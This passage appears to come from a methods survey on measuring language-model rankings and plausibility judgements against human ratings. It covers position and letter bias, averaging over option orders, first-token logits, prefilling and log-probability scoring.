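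A method can place good items near the top and still be unstable. One of the tested corrections for position bias put a relevant item in the top five more often than any other method, for every model and both datasets, but its permutation consistency was below 0.13.

The order in which options are listed seems to matter most when the options are close. In *Consider, Then Choose*, Huang, Teng and colleagues (2026) had the model Qwen3-8B choose among 20 categories by its letter scores, and also asked it about each category separately. Shuffling the categories changed 7% of the choices when the separate answers clearly favoured one category, and more than a third when the favourite had less than 80% of the probability. On Ash's question, the ranking of "relieved" and "accomplished" would therefore be especially likely to change if the options were shuffled.

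### From long lists to a few options

The same kind of effect applies to answer options, but these figures don't indicate its size. A list of 25 films contains 300 pairs, many of them nearly equal for a given user, while a Social IQa question has three pairs. None of the studies measured the permutation consistency of written rankings on Social IQa, CommonsenseQA or natural language inference.

The evidence from shorter lists is mixed. In preliminary tests for *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both* (2026), two models ranked texts by how humorous or persuasive they were, and put the first-listed text last in 4% to 73% of the rankings, depending on the model and the type of text. With five levels of each quality, chance would give about 20%. Both extremes came from the same model, Qwen 72B, which suggests that the direction of the position effect can't be predicted from the model alone.

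By contrast, *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) found almost no relation between a response's position and its rank in 15,000 rankings of five responses. The correlation was 0.047, and the response in each position was ranked first 17.9% to 22.4% of the time. This is weak evidence that the rankings are stable, because a model that ranked the responses at random would also treat all positions equally, and its permutation consistency would be 0.

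Larger models may be less sensitive to option order. In October 2026, Li, Li and colleagues (*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*) tested eight models on MMLU, a large exam with four options per question. They moved the correct answer to A on every question, then to B, C and D, and measured accuracy each time. The table gives the gap in accuracy between the best and worst positions, in percentage points, first for a plain answer and then with "Let's think step by step" added to the prompt.

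| Model | Plain answer | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (685 billion parameters) | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4 (1.6 trillion) | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 (size not public) | 3.6 | 3.6 |

The smallest model clearly has the most position bias, but among the larger models the gap does not shrink steadily with size when they answer without step-by-step prompting. The model with 235 billion parameters has a wider gap than the one with 8 billion. These results only partly support Li and colleagues' conclusion that scale substantially reduces position bias. Step-by-step prompting has a more consistent effect, narrowing the gap for six of the eight models, though GPT-5.2 still had a gap of 20.8 points on questions in Chinese.

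The experiment measures only the chosen answer, so the lower ranks could still change when the top answer doesn't. Moving an answer also changes its letter, which can itself affect the model's choice. The judge models used by Chen and colleagues have 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the direct-ranking prompt tells them to output only letters, which rules out step-by-step reasoning. One of them, Mistral, had almost no agreement with people on Social IQa. Either unreadable lists or a strong order effect could cause this.

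### Averaging over different orders

The most thorough remedy is to give the model the options in every possible order and combine the rankings. For 125 questions, one run takes 750 calls to the model on Social IQa, where the three options have 6 possible orders, and 15,000 on CommonsenseQA, where the five options have 120.

*Metric assessment protocol in the context of answer fluctuation on MCQ tasks* (2025) describes ways to use fewer orderings. One uses the original order and its reverse, which shows every pair both ways round but always leaves the middle of three options in the middle. Another shifts the list one place at a time (ABC, BCA, CAB), so every option takes every position once, but A still comes before B in two of the three lists. A random selection of orderings has no fixed bias of this kind, though a small one can be unbalanced by chance.

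In *Found in the Middle*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) randomly shuffled the items in the prompt on tasks with a known correct order, such as sorting ten arithmetic expressions by value. They combined the rankings from 20 shuffles into the Kemeny ranking, the order that disagrees with them on the fewest pairs in total. For arithmetic, the tau with the correct order rose from 0.35 to 0.53 for Mistral 7B and from 0.84 to 0.90 for GPT-4. Across their tasks, five shuffles gave 67% of the improvement that twenty gave. Making the sampling more random had little effect and sometimes did harm, so repeated runs of one prompt are a poor substitute for shuffling.

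Trying two orders and adding more only when the two rankings disagree would take fewer model calls still. This assumes that disagreement between two orders predicts disagreement among others, which Du tested on lists of 20 items, using two models and two datasets. Disagreement between two orders poorly predicted disagreement among four new ones, with correlations between −0.06 and 0.28. The correlations rose to between 0.60 and 0.72 when the four included the original two orders, but then the two measures of disagreement were partly based on the same rankings.

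The model can also build the ranking by choosing the best option, removing it from the list and choosing again. In the 2025 study by Bito and colleagues, this raised the agreement between rankings of 30 films listed in original and reversed order from 0.47 to 0.69. It also improved agreement for books, but put fewer of the user's favourites in the top five. Ranking three options this way takes only two choices and ranking five takes four, because the last option is left over.

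| Method | Calls for three options | Calls for five options |
|---|---|---|
| One list | 1 | 1 |
| List and its reverse | 2 | 2 |
| Choosing the best repeatedly | 2 | 4 |
| Shifting the list one place at a time | 3 | 5 |
| Every pair in both orders | 6 | 20 |
| Every order | 6 | 120 |

### Comparing two options at a time

A pairwise prompt shows the model two options and asks which is better. This avoids long lists and faulty replies, but the order of the options can still affect the answer. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four models each compared 1,200 pairs in both orders. When they had to choose one option, they sometimes reversed their verdict by picking the same position both times. This happened in 24% of pairs for GPT-OSS-120b and up to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. A single comparison would have recorded each of these as a clear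 preference. Running both orders lets the researcher count them as ties, which a written ranking of the full list doesn't allow.

Because the model judges each pair separately, cycles can appear even if every pair gets the same verdict in both orders. The coefficient of consistency, ζ, counts them:

ζ = 1 − T/Tmax

T is the number of groups of three options whose preferences form a cycle, and Tmax is the largest number possible. With three options Tmax is 1, so ζ is either 0 or 1, and with five options Tmax is 5. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) notes that a simple count gives a near tie the same weight as a clear reversal, and adds a measure of the size of each violation.

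A ranking without cycles may still change from one run to the next. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, had three models compare homeless households by need and emergency patients by urgency. Llama always had the highest ζ, but Qwen's rankings varied least from run to run. A judge that picked a random order at the start of each run and answered every comparison accordingly would never produce a cycle, but its rankings would be worthless.

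### Combining the rankings

The Borda count is a simple way to combine rankings. With three options, first place earns 3 points, second place 2 and third place 1. The next table applies it to six invented replies to Ash's question, one for each order of the list.

| Order in the prompt | Model's ranking | Relieved | Accomplished | Proud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| relieved, accomplished, proud | proud, relieved, accomplished | 2 | 1 | 3 |
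| relieved, proud, accomplished | relieved, proud, accomplished | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| accomplished, relieved, proud | proud, accomplished, relieved | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| accomplished, proud, relieved | accomplished, proud, relieved | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| proud, relieved, accomplished | proud, relieved, accomplished | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| proud, accomplished, relieved | proud, relieved, accomplished | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **11** | **9** | **16** |

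The combined order is "proud", "relieved", "accomplished", the same as the human order. The six rankings have a permutation consistency of only 0.2, so a researcher who used a single list could easily have got a different result. If the model had repeated each list in the order given, every option would have scored 12 points. This three-way tie would be the right result, since the replies would contain no information about the options.

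Wang, Wang and Huang (2025), in *Ranked Voting based Self-Consistency of Large Language Models*, sampled eight rankings for each CommonsenseQA question, combined them with the Borda count, and compared the winner with a majority vote over eight single answers. Across ten models, the Borda count changed accuracy by between −0.08 and +2.87 percentage points. The order below first place therefore seems to contain some useful information, at least about the official answer. The study did not compare the models' rankings with human rankings.

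A Bradley-Terry model gives each option a score s, chosen to fit the pairwise results as well as possible. The probability that option i ranks above option j is

p(i above j) = exp(s_i) / (exp(s_i) + exp(s_j))

In the six rankings, "proud" is above each of the other options five times, and "relieved" is above "accomplished" four times. With the score for "accomplished" set to 0, the best fit gives "relieved" 0.53 and "proud" 1.90. These scores restore some of the distances that a single ranking loses, but they measure how reliably the model puts one option above another, not how plausible the options are.

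When every pair has the same number of comparisons, Bradley-Terry and Borda give the same order. Bradley-Terry is more useful when some pairs have more comparisons than others, or when the judge gives probabilities instead of simple verdicts. Bradley-Terry worked better than averaging the pairwise probabilities for most judge models in *Who can we trust?* (2026), which ranked summaries.

Neither method can correct an error that appears in every order. If the model wrongly puts "accomplished" first in all six rankings, the combined ranking will too.

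## First-token logits: reading the order from the model's next-token scores

With first-token logits, the model never writes a list, so there are no missing or repeated options to repair. However, the logits of the letters may come from the wrong token, or may reflect a bias toward certain letters rather than the content of the options.

### From logits to a ranking

For Ash's question, the prompt from Chen and colleagues ends with "Answer:". A chat model receives the prompt inside a template, followed by a marker that opens the model's turn. The researcher then reads the logits of A, B and C for the next token.

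Suppose they are 20, 18 and 15. Sorting them gives "relieved", "accomplished", "proud", and a ranking needs nothing more. A comparison with people's vote shares also needs numbers that add up to 1, and there are two common ways to get them:

| | A. relieved | B. accomplished | C. proud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 20 | 18 | 15 |
| Softmax | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Logit divided by the sum | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.28 |

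The order is the same, but the softmax row makes the model look nearly certain, while the last row makes it look nearly undecided. Only softmax matches how the model generates text. If the model samples tokens in proportion to their probabilities, 88% of replies that start with one of these letters will start with A.

Shares of the sum have no such meaning, because adding the same number to every logit changes the shares but not the model's behaviour. For example, logits of −1, −3 and −6 have the same gaps as 20, 18 and 15, so softmax again gives 0.88, 0.12 and 0.01. Dividing each logit by their sum gives 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, which reverses the order.

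Chen and colleagues say they normalise the scores but don't give the formula. The choice of formula doesn't affect tau or rho if the logits are all positive, but it can greatly change measures that compare the distributions themselves, such as KL divergence.

They also average the ranks from three runs, as they do for direct ranking. This has little effect here, because logits are computed before any random sampling, so the same prompt gives practically the same logits each time. Averaging adds information only if the runs differ in something, such as the order of the options.

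### Which token is the letter?

Meta's Llama 3.1 has separate tokens for "D" (token 35) and "D" with a space in front (token 423), so each has its own logit. After a prompt that ends in "Answer:", the next token is usually the letter with its space. If the prompt already ends in a space, the next token is usually the letter alone.

*Mind the Gap* (2025) compared the two arrangements on 15 models. Ending the prompt at the colon and reading the letter with its space raised every model's MMLU accuracy, by 0.1 to 2.5 percentage points, and Qwen 2.5 72B replaced Llama 3.1 70B Instruct as the top model. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right continuation for a short text, Qwen 2.5 72B gained more than 11 points.

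These results leave open which token to read from a chat model. The chat template puts a marker, and often a line break, between "Answer:" and the reply, so the bare letter may be the more natural next token. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried both tokens on 240 reading-comprehension questions with three Qwen3 models of 4 to 14 billion parameters. Both tokens gave the same top option 96% to 98% of the time. Researchers can also avoid the choice by adding the two tokens' probabilities (not their logits).

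A worse error occurs when the options share a first token. Some vocabularies split a space and the character after it into two tokens. If the software looks up only the first token of each option, it reads the score of the space every time. Guo and colleagues found this error with five numerical ratings, each preceded by a space. In all seven models they tested, the five ratings had identical scores, so they could not be ranked.

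### Probability that falls on no option

Normalising over the letters discards the probability assigned to the rest of the vocabulary. Suppose a model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.005, and gives "Sure" 0.9. Normalising gives the letters 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14, which look like ordinary answer probabilities even though the model would most likely have started its reply with "Sure".

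Guo and colleagues call the total probability of the options' first tokens the option mass, and treat a median below 0.5 as a warning. In their main experiment, the prompt quoted a reading question with four lettered answers, then asked whether 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 of a hundred readers would get it right. In one example, Qwen3-4B gave practically all its probability to "A", the answer to the quoted question. The option mass was about five trillionths, but normalising the probabilities of the five numbers still produced a forecast.

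Averaged over the three Qwen3 models, these forecasts had an AUC of 0.49. AUC is the chance that a reader who answered correctly has a higher forecast than one who didn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. This mix-up is unlikely with a prompt like the one about Ash, which contains only one question. It is a bigger risk when a judge model assesses someone else's answer to a multiple-choice question.

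The order can still be informative when option mass is low. The same study examined a confidence score from the software library lm-polygraph, which asks a model whether its own answer is true. The words "True" and "False" together had a median probability below one in ten million, yet their relative probabilities predicted whether the answer was correct, with an AUC of 0.66 on MMLU and 0.86 on a set of trivia questions. Researchers can therefore treat low option mass as a warning, but to find out whether the order is good, they need to compare it with something outside the model, such as human rankings.

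Option mass can vary widely even on a simple task. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) measured the probability that instruction-tuned models would give a valid answer when asked to pick a number. When the models chose from 30 numbers, this probability ranged from 0.21 to almost 1 in the settings the study kept for analysis, and was as low as 0.002 in those it excluded.

### The places below first

Since the prompt asks for one option, the logits reflect how strongly the model favors each option as its top choice. If they are 20 for A, 5.1 for B and 5.0 for C, the model will almost always answer A, and B and C are nearly tied. Sorting the logits still puts B second and C third, but a slight preference for the letter B would be enough to explain that order.

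Votes from MNLI and ChaosNLI also record only each annotator's first choice, although the VariErr NLI annotators could choose several labels. Chen and colleagues designed this method for VariErr NLI, because both the logits and the votes can be turned into a distribution over the labels. But the spread of one model's possible replies need not resemble the spread of opinion among people, and is often much narrower.

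The method suits ratings less well than rankings. A model that would rate "relieved" as a good answer, as people do, could still give it a tiny probability because the prompt allows only one answer and the model would rate "proud" slightly higher.

One way to check the lower places is to remove the top option and ask the model again. If "relieved" still scores higher than "accomplished" without "proud" in the list, the model does rank it higher. With three options, this takes only one more call.

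### When the first token and the written answer disagree

The letter a model scores as most probable sometimes differs from the answer it then writes. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, February 2024) measured how often this happens in six chat models, using MMLU and 414 survey questions from OpinionQA, which Santurkar and colleagues compiled. Each survey question appeared ten times with its options shuffled. A separate model, trained on hand-labelled replies, identified the option chosen in each written answer.

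On the survey questions, the first token and the written answer disagreed in up to 66.2% of cases for Llama 2 7B and 13.3% for Llama 2 70B. The results on MMLU were similar:

| Model | Disagreement | Accuracy, written answer | Accuracy, first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
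| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

Two readings with similar accuracy can still disagree often. The two readings of Mistral 7B v0.1 differ by less than a point in accuracy but give different answers to about one question in seven.

The models always wrote their most probable token, so a reply that opened with an option letter and stuck to it had to match the first-token reading. Most of the disagreement must therefore come from replies that opened in some other way, such as with "Sure!" or a refusal. Llama 2 7B refused 51.4% of the survey questions and every MMLU question in the "moral scenarios" category, but an answer could still be read from the letter logits each time. A considerable share of the mismatches had causes other than refusals.

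Stricter instructions usually helped, but a sample answer in the prompt could make things worse. When the prompt showed the format with a dummy question ending in "Answer: C", C was Llama 2 70B's most probable letter about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% when the prompt only told it to start with a letter. The written answers were spread more evenly. Changing the sample to "Answer: A/B/C" moved both the first tokens and the written answers towards A and B.

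When Wang and colleagues shuffled the options, written answers also changed less for five of the six models. Part of this stability may come from refusals, since a model that refuses the same question every time counts as consistent.

Sometimes the answer letter comes after the first token. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, noticed that Llama 2 models start with a space token and that Google's Gemma 7B usually repeats "Answer:" before giving its letter. Gemma's accuracy on MMLU was 30.2% when scored by first token and 50.8% when scored by its written answers. Reading the second token for Llama and the third for Gemma made the results slightly more stable, but still less stable than the written answers.

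More recent models seem to follow the format better. Guo and colleagues ran their Qwen3 models with thinking turned off, and on the 240 reading questions the most probable letter matched the written answer every time their software could find one. That is a big improvement on Llama 2, although reading questions rarely provoke refusals. Mistral 7B v0.2, the only one of Chen and colleagues' judge models in the table above, had a disagreement rate of 10.2%.

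Solved examples in the prompt can still make newer models' accuracy depend more on the position of the correct answer. When Li and colleagues added five solved questions, the accuracy gap between the best and worst positions grew from 15.3 to 56.9 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B and from 1.6 to 10.1 for DeepSeek-V3.2, but shrank from 3.6 to 2.2 for GPT-5.2. These figures come from written answers, so reading the text instead of the logits would not have avoided the problem.

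With reasoning models, the researcher has to wait until the reasoning ends before reading the letters.

### Starting the answer for the model

A common remedy for mismatch is prefilling. The researcher writes the first words of the model's reply, such as "The correct option is:", and reads the logits of the token that follows. Because the model continues from these words, a letter is the obvious next token. Prefilling also helps distinguish "A" as a choice of option from "A" as the first word of a sentence such as "A possible answer could be C".

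Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) tested this on eight open models and 14 sets of questions in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*. They also checked how often the most probable token in the whole vocabulary was an option letter. The table shows results for four of the models on Social IQa, with and without prefilling. To measure accuracy, they compared only the letters' scores, as the logit method does.

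| Model | First token is a letter | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6% → 99.9% | 70.9% → 72.3% |
| Qwen2 7B | 90.9% → 99.4% | 75.6% → 76.1% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 56.5% → 53.9% | 74.2% → 75.8% |
| Phi-4 14B | 35.7% → 93.3% | 71.7% → 77.3% |

Prefilling made Phi-4 far more likely to start with a letter but raised accuracy by only 5.6 points. Without prefilling, a letter was the top token only about a third of the time, yet the highest-scoring letter was the official answer in 71.7% of questions. As with "True" and "False" in lm-polygraph, the scores were informative even for options the model was not about to write.

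The benefit was much larger for some models, such as Gemma 2 9B, which gained an average of 25.9 points across the 14 sets. Prompting the model to answer with only the option was less reliable than prefilling and sometimes lowered accuracy. Prefilling could also lower accuracy, as it did for Gemma 7B, which fell from 77.5% to 64.3% on a set of moral stories.

Prefilling can also fail to produce a valid answer. Mistral Nemo was slightly less likely to start its answer with a letter after prefilling, and in the paper *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Mistral 7B Instruct with prefilling gave valid numbers a total probability below one in ten thousand. A prefilled phrase also changes which token should come next. If the phrase ends in a space, that token is the letter without a leading space. The researcher therefore has to check the tokens and the options' total probability again after adding the phrase.

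Guo and colleagues found that prefilling raised the median option mass above one half in all nine models they tested with their forecasting prompt. The AUC of the Qwen3 forecasts rose from 0.49 to 0.62, but by squared error they were still slightly worse than predicting 50% every time.

All of these tests score a single choice or a forecast, so they don't show whether prefilling brings the second and later places in the model's ranking closer to the human order.

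### Letter bias and its correction

Models also choose some letters more often than others. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) measured this selection bias in 20 models. On 1,000 MMLU questions whose correct answers were evenly spread over the four letters, Llama 30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D only 15.8%. Moving every correct answer to A raised the model's accuracy on MMLU from 53.1% to 68.2%, while moving them all to D lowered it to 41.2%.

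The first option is normally labelled A, so a preference for A could be a preference for the letter or for the position. The study measured bias as the standard deviation of accuracy across the letters, which was 5.5 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU. To separate the two causes, it first shuffled the letters, so that the first option might be labelled C, and the bias was still 5.1 points. Removing the letters and having the model write out its chosen option reduced the bias to 1.0, so most of it came from the letters. Llama 30B and some other models still had a pronounced bias without letters, which suggests that position also contributed.

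The study's correction, PriDe, estimates the model's general preference for each letter, called the prior, and divides it out. It assumes that a letter's probability is proportional to this prior multiplied by the probability the model would give the option beside that letter if it had no preference among letters.

To estimate the prior, the researcher shifts the options one place at a time until each has appeared once beside every letter. If pₖ(i) is the probability of letter i in the k-th of these n orders, then

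prior(i) = softmax( (1/n) Σₖ log pₖ(i) )

Every letter has met every option, so the options contribute the same amount to each average. Any difference that remains belongs to the letters. The corrected probability of the option beside letter i is then

corrected(i) ∝ p(i) / prior(i)

where ∝ means that the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1.

Here is the calculation for Ash's question, with invented probabilities:

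| Options beside A, B, C | p(A) | p(B) | p(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| relieved, accomplished, proud | 0.48 | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| accomplished, proud, relieved | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.19 |
| proud, relieved, accomplished | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| **Estimated prior** | **0.50** | **0.30** | **0.20** |

In the first row, "relieved" scores highest, at 0.48. Dividing that row by the prior and rescaling gives 0.30 for "relieved", 0.20 for "accomplished" and 0.50 for "proud". "Proud" had been second only because it was labelled C, the letter with the lowest prior. The corrected order matches the human one.

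The prior combines letter and position, because the first option is always A. That is no problem for the correction, which removes both.

PriDe saves computation by estimating the prior on a small share of the questions, such as 5%, and using the average for the rest. For the 125 Social IQa questions with human ratings, 5% would be about six questions, very few for a reliable estimate. With a dataset this small, running every question in all three orders and combining the results is simpler and takes 375 calls.

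When PriDe changed a model's answer, the new answer was usually the option that had ranked second before, especially in larger models. This is some evidence that the second-ranked option is often a serious alternative to the first, but it doesn't show whether third, fourth and fifth place are meaningful.

PriDe assumes that a letter's advantage doesn't change with the options. It also can't help if the researcher reads the wrong token. In *Look at the Text*, the first token and the written answer disagreed more than half the time for Gemma 7B and Llama 2 7B. For both models, the written answers had less selection bias than the PriDe-corrected first-token answers.

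In *SCOPE*, Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025) measure position bias by repeatedly sending the model a multiple-choice prompt with no meaningful content and counting which positions it picks. This needs no logits, so it also works on models that return only text. They use the result to decide where to place the correct answer, which makes lucky guesses less likely but doesn't correct a ranking. In their preliminary tests, placing correct answers in positions Claude 3 Haiku seldom picked lowered its MMLU accuracy from 67.0% to 53.3%.

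### Labels that always have the same letter

The inference prompt from Chen and colleagues always lists "A. Entailment B. Neutral C. Contradiction". The logit for A is therefore the sum of a bias toward the letter and a score for entailment, and the data can't be used to separate the two.

A preference for the letter A matters less on Social IQa, where A stands for a different option in each question. It helps good options on some questions and poor ones on others, so it mostly adds noise. On natural language inference, A always stands for entailment, so the preference moves entailment up on all 500 sentence pairs. This could raise or lower the agreement with people, depending on which labels they tend to choose, and the average tau would not show this effect.

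Running each pair in three shifted orders and averaging the log-probabilities for each label would cancel the letter preference, under the same assumption as PriDe. The model might still favour the word "neutral" wherever it appears. Reordering can't remove that preference, but comparing the label's average share of the model's probability with its share of the human votes would reveal it.

### Which models give access to the scores

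Anyone who runs an open-weight model, such as Qwen3 or Llama, can read every logit. Commercial models are available only through their companies' interfaces, which often return just text. *MORABLES* (2025), a test of moral reasoning with fables, reported that OpenAI's interface for GPT-4o gave log-probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens, while Gemini Flash 2.0, Claude 3.5, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 did not offer this. Providers change these features from one model to the next, so the 2025 list may not apply to their current models.

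The 20 highest log-probabilities are enough to rank the options if they include every option's letter, as they consistently did for GPT-4o. The difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between the two logits, so both give the same order and softmax values. If two letters are missing from the 20, the researcher knows only that both rank below the others.

The first-token method in its original form can't be used on some of the newest models, even with access to log-probabilities. According to Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5*, users can't turn off thinking on Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Fable 5.1, so they can't make the answer letter the first token. Claude models from version 4.6 onwards also don't support prefilling, according to the software company Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026). Direct ranking and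 scored plausibility can still be used because they need only text.

When a model's interface doesn't return token probabilities, researchers can estimate them by asking the same question many times and counting how often the model answers with each letter. Zheng and colleagues did this for GPT-3.5 Turbo, using 100 replies per question. Counting works well for the leading options but poorly for the rest. An option with a probability of 0.5% has about a 60% chance of never appearing in 100 replies, so several options on a five-option question can easily tie for last with zero counts.

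## Probability of the whole answer compared with prompted judgement

An older method scores the words of each answer instead of a letter that stands for it. For Ash's question, the researcher puts "proud" after the question and looks up its probability as a continuation, then does the same with "relieved" and "accomplished". The most probable answer ranks first. The prompt contains no list or letters that could bias the result. The model also doesn't have to follow instructions, so the method works on base models, which have had no instruction tuning.

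### Adding up the tokens

Many answers have more than one token. The probability of the whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and multiplying probabilities is equivalent to adding their logarithms:

log P(answer | question) = Σ log P(token t | question, earlier tokens of the answer)

If "very" has a probability of 0.1 after the question, and "proud" has 0.2 after "very", the log-probability of "very proud" is −2.30 − 1.61 = −3.91. The closer the sum is to zero, the more probable the answer.

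This sum depends on an answer's length and wording as well as how well it fits the question. Every extra token can only lower the sum, so long answers tend to rank below short ones. Answers with rare words also tend to rank below answers with common ones. Different wordings of the same answer also split the probability between them. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a CommonsenseQA question that asks what someone should use to submerge himself in water. "Whirlpool bath" is the only sensible option, but the model could also continue with "bathtub", which is not on the list, and any probability it gives to "bathtub" is no longer available for "whirlpool bath".

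Rewording an answer without changing its meaning can reverse a ranking based on probability. When asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but "Canada" a higher probability than "U.S. of A.".

### Two corrections

Length normalisation divides the sum of the token log-probabilities by the number of tokens, which gives the average per token. *Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning* (2026) still uses it to compare models with people on ambiguous Turkish sentences.

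The other correction subtracts the answer's log-probability without the question:

corrected score = log P(answer | question) − log P(answer | neutral text)

The neutral text is a short phrase, such as "the answer is:", that introduces an answer without mentioning the question. An answer with rare words has a low probability after both the question and the neutral text, so most of the penalty for rare words cancels.

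One example from Holtzman and colleagues is the question of why a bar closed. GPT-3 gave "it was crowded" a higher probability than "it was 3 AM", although bars usually close because it is late. The correction reversed the order. In the table below, the −16 is their approximate figure, and the other log-probabilities are invented to match the order they report.

| | it was crowded | it was 3 AM |
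|---|---|---|
| Tokens, with the full stop | 4 | 5 |
| Log-probability after "The bar closed because" | −12 | −16 |
| Average per token | −3.0 | −3.2 |
| Log-probability after "because" alone | −14 | −21 |
| Corrected score | 2 | 5 |

Here, length normalisation narrows the gap but leaves the order wrong. By the corrected scores, mentioning the bar makes "it was 3 AM" about 150 times as probable, but "it was crowded" only about 7 times as probable.

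In theory, the corrected score ranks the options in the same order as reversing the question and measuring how probable "the bar closed" is after each answer. The measured text is then the same for every option, so different wordings can't compete for probability. When Holtzman and colleagues changed "3 AM" to "3:30 AM", the answer's log-probability fell from about −16 to −20, but the log-probability of the bar closing, measured after the answer, stayed at about −12.

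They conclude that uncorrected probabilities do worse mainly because of competition between wordings. Their results for the largest GPT-3 model only partly support this. On COPA, a test of causes and effects with two options per question, the model scored 85.2% with uncorrected probabilities. Reversing the questions should have raised its accuracy but instead lowered it to 83.6%, possibly because the reversed sentences were less natural.

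The correction itself raised accuracy on COPA and several other tests, but not on all of them. These are the percentages for the same model:

| Test | Uncorrected | Length-normalised | Question-free probability subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | 85.2 | 82.8 | 89.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| OpenBookQA | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| HellaSwag | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |

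Holtzman and colleagues suggest that many wrong endings in HellaSwag are strange whatever text comes before them. Subtracting the probability an ending has without that text removes this clue. On ARC Easy, the right answer is often a stock phrase that is probable whatever the question.

The same problem could affect plausibility rankings. "Happy" is a likely answer to almost any question about how someone feels after a success, and it would be plausible for Ash. The correction would lower its score because it is so often right, but people rating its plausibility would have no reason to mark it down. The accuracy figures can't show how often this happens, because they count only the top answer.

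### Does a prompt test an extra skill?

Researchers can also ask a model which answer is more plausible. In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) argue that this tests an additional skill. For the fragment "The keys to the cabinet", a direct test compares the probabilities of "is" and "are" as the next word, while a prompt quotes the fragment and asks which word is most likely to come next. To answer the prompt correctly, the model needs the same knowledge of grammar, but it also has to understand the question and report the result, so a wrong answer doesn't prove that the knowledge is missing.

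Hu and Levy compared direct probabilities with prompted judgements on six models, three of Google's Flan-T5 models and three versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. One task used 395 sentence pairs such as "The archer released the arrow" and "The archer released the interview". Direct probabilities nearly always did as well as prompts or better. The two methods agreed less as the prompts became less like ordinary next-word prediction.

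A model's probabilities are by definition the right measure of its next-word predictions, but they are only a proxy for plausibility. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) describes a sentence's probability as a mixture of how likely people are to express the message and how they are likely to word it. People also seldom state what everyone knows, such as that a banana is yellow, so a plausible statement can be improbable as text. With a prompt, researchers can at least ask about plausibility alone.

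One way to control for wording is to compare the probability of the same sentence in two contexts, since its length and word frequency are the same in both. *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)* (Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues, 2024) did this with 4,374 items. In one, a piano is in front of Ali, who turns either left or right. "The piano is right of Ali" should be more probable after a left turn. All 20 models, with up to 70 billion parameters, did worse than people overall. The models' accuracy also varied with features that had little or no effect on people's accuracy, such as an item's average word frequency.

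### Kauf and colleagues' test of small models

Kauf, Chersoni and colleagues (2024) make the most direct comparison for plausibility in *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*. They used about 2,000 sentences in minimal pairs, which differ only in the detail that makes one sentence less plausible. They tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral, Falcon and MPT, all with 7 billion parameters. A model got a pair right by log-probability if the sum of its token log-probabilities was higher for the plausible sentence.

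The hardest pairs swapped two people, as in "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny". Both sentences contain the same words, so word frequency can't explain a difference, and both events are possible. People's average ratings put the right sentence first in 95% of these pairs. Mistral's scores, as shares of pairs, were:

| Method | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence log-probability | 0.82 | 0.73 |
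| Choose the more plausible of two sentences | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Judge one sentence, with a definition of plausibility | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Rate each sentence from 1 to 7 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Say whether each sentence is plausible | 0.14 | 0.46 |

The scores for ratings look low partly because a pair counted as correct only if the plausible sentence had the higher rating, so ties counted as wrong. A model that picked whole numbers from 1 to 7 at random would tie on one pair in seven and score 0.43 rather than 0.50. The base model's 0.46 is close to that, and the tuned model's 0.61 is clearly better. In the last row, the model had to answer "yes" to the plausible sentence and "no" to the implausible one, so chance is 0.25. The base model scored below that, probably because it often gave both sentences the same answer.

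Falcon and MPT performed at chance on every prompt. Their log-probabilities were right on 71% to 79% of the same pairs, and on more than 90% of the easier ones. These models contained information about plausibility that the prompts did not elicit.

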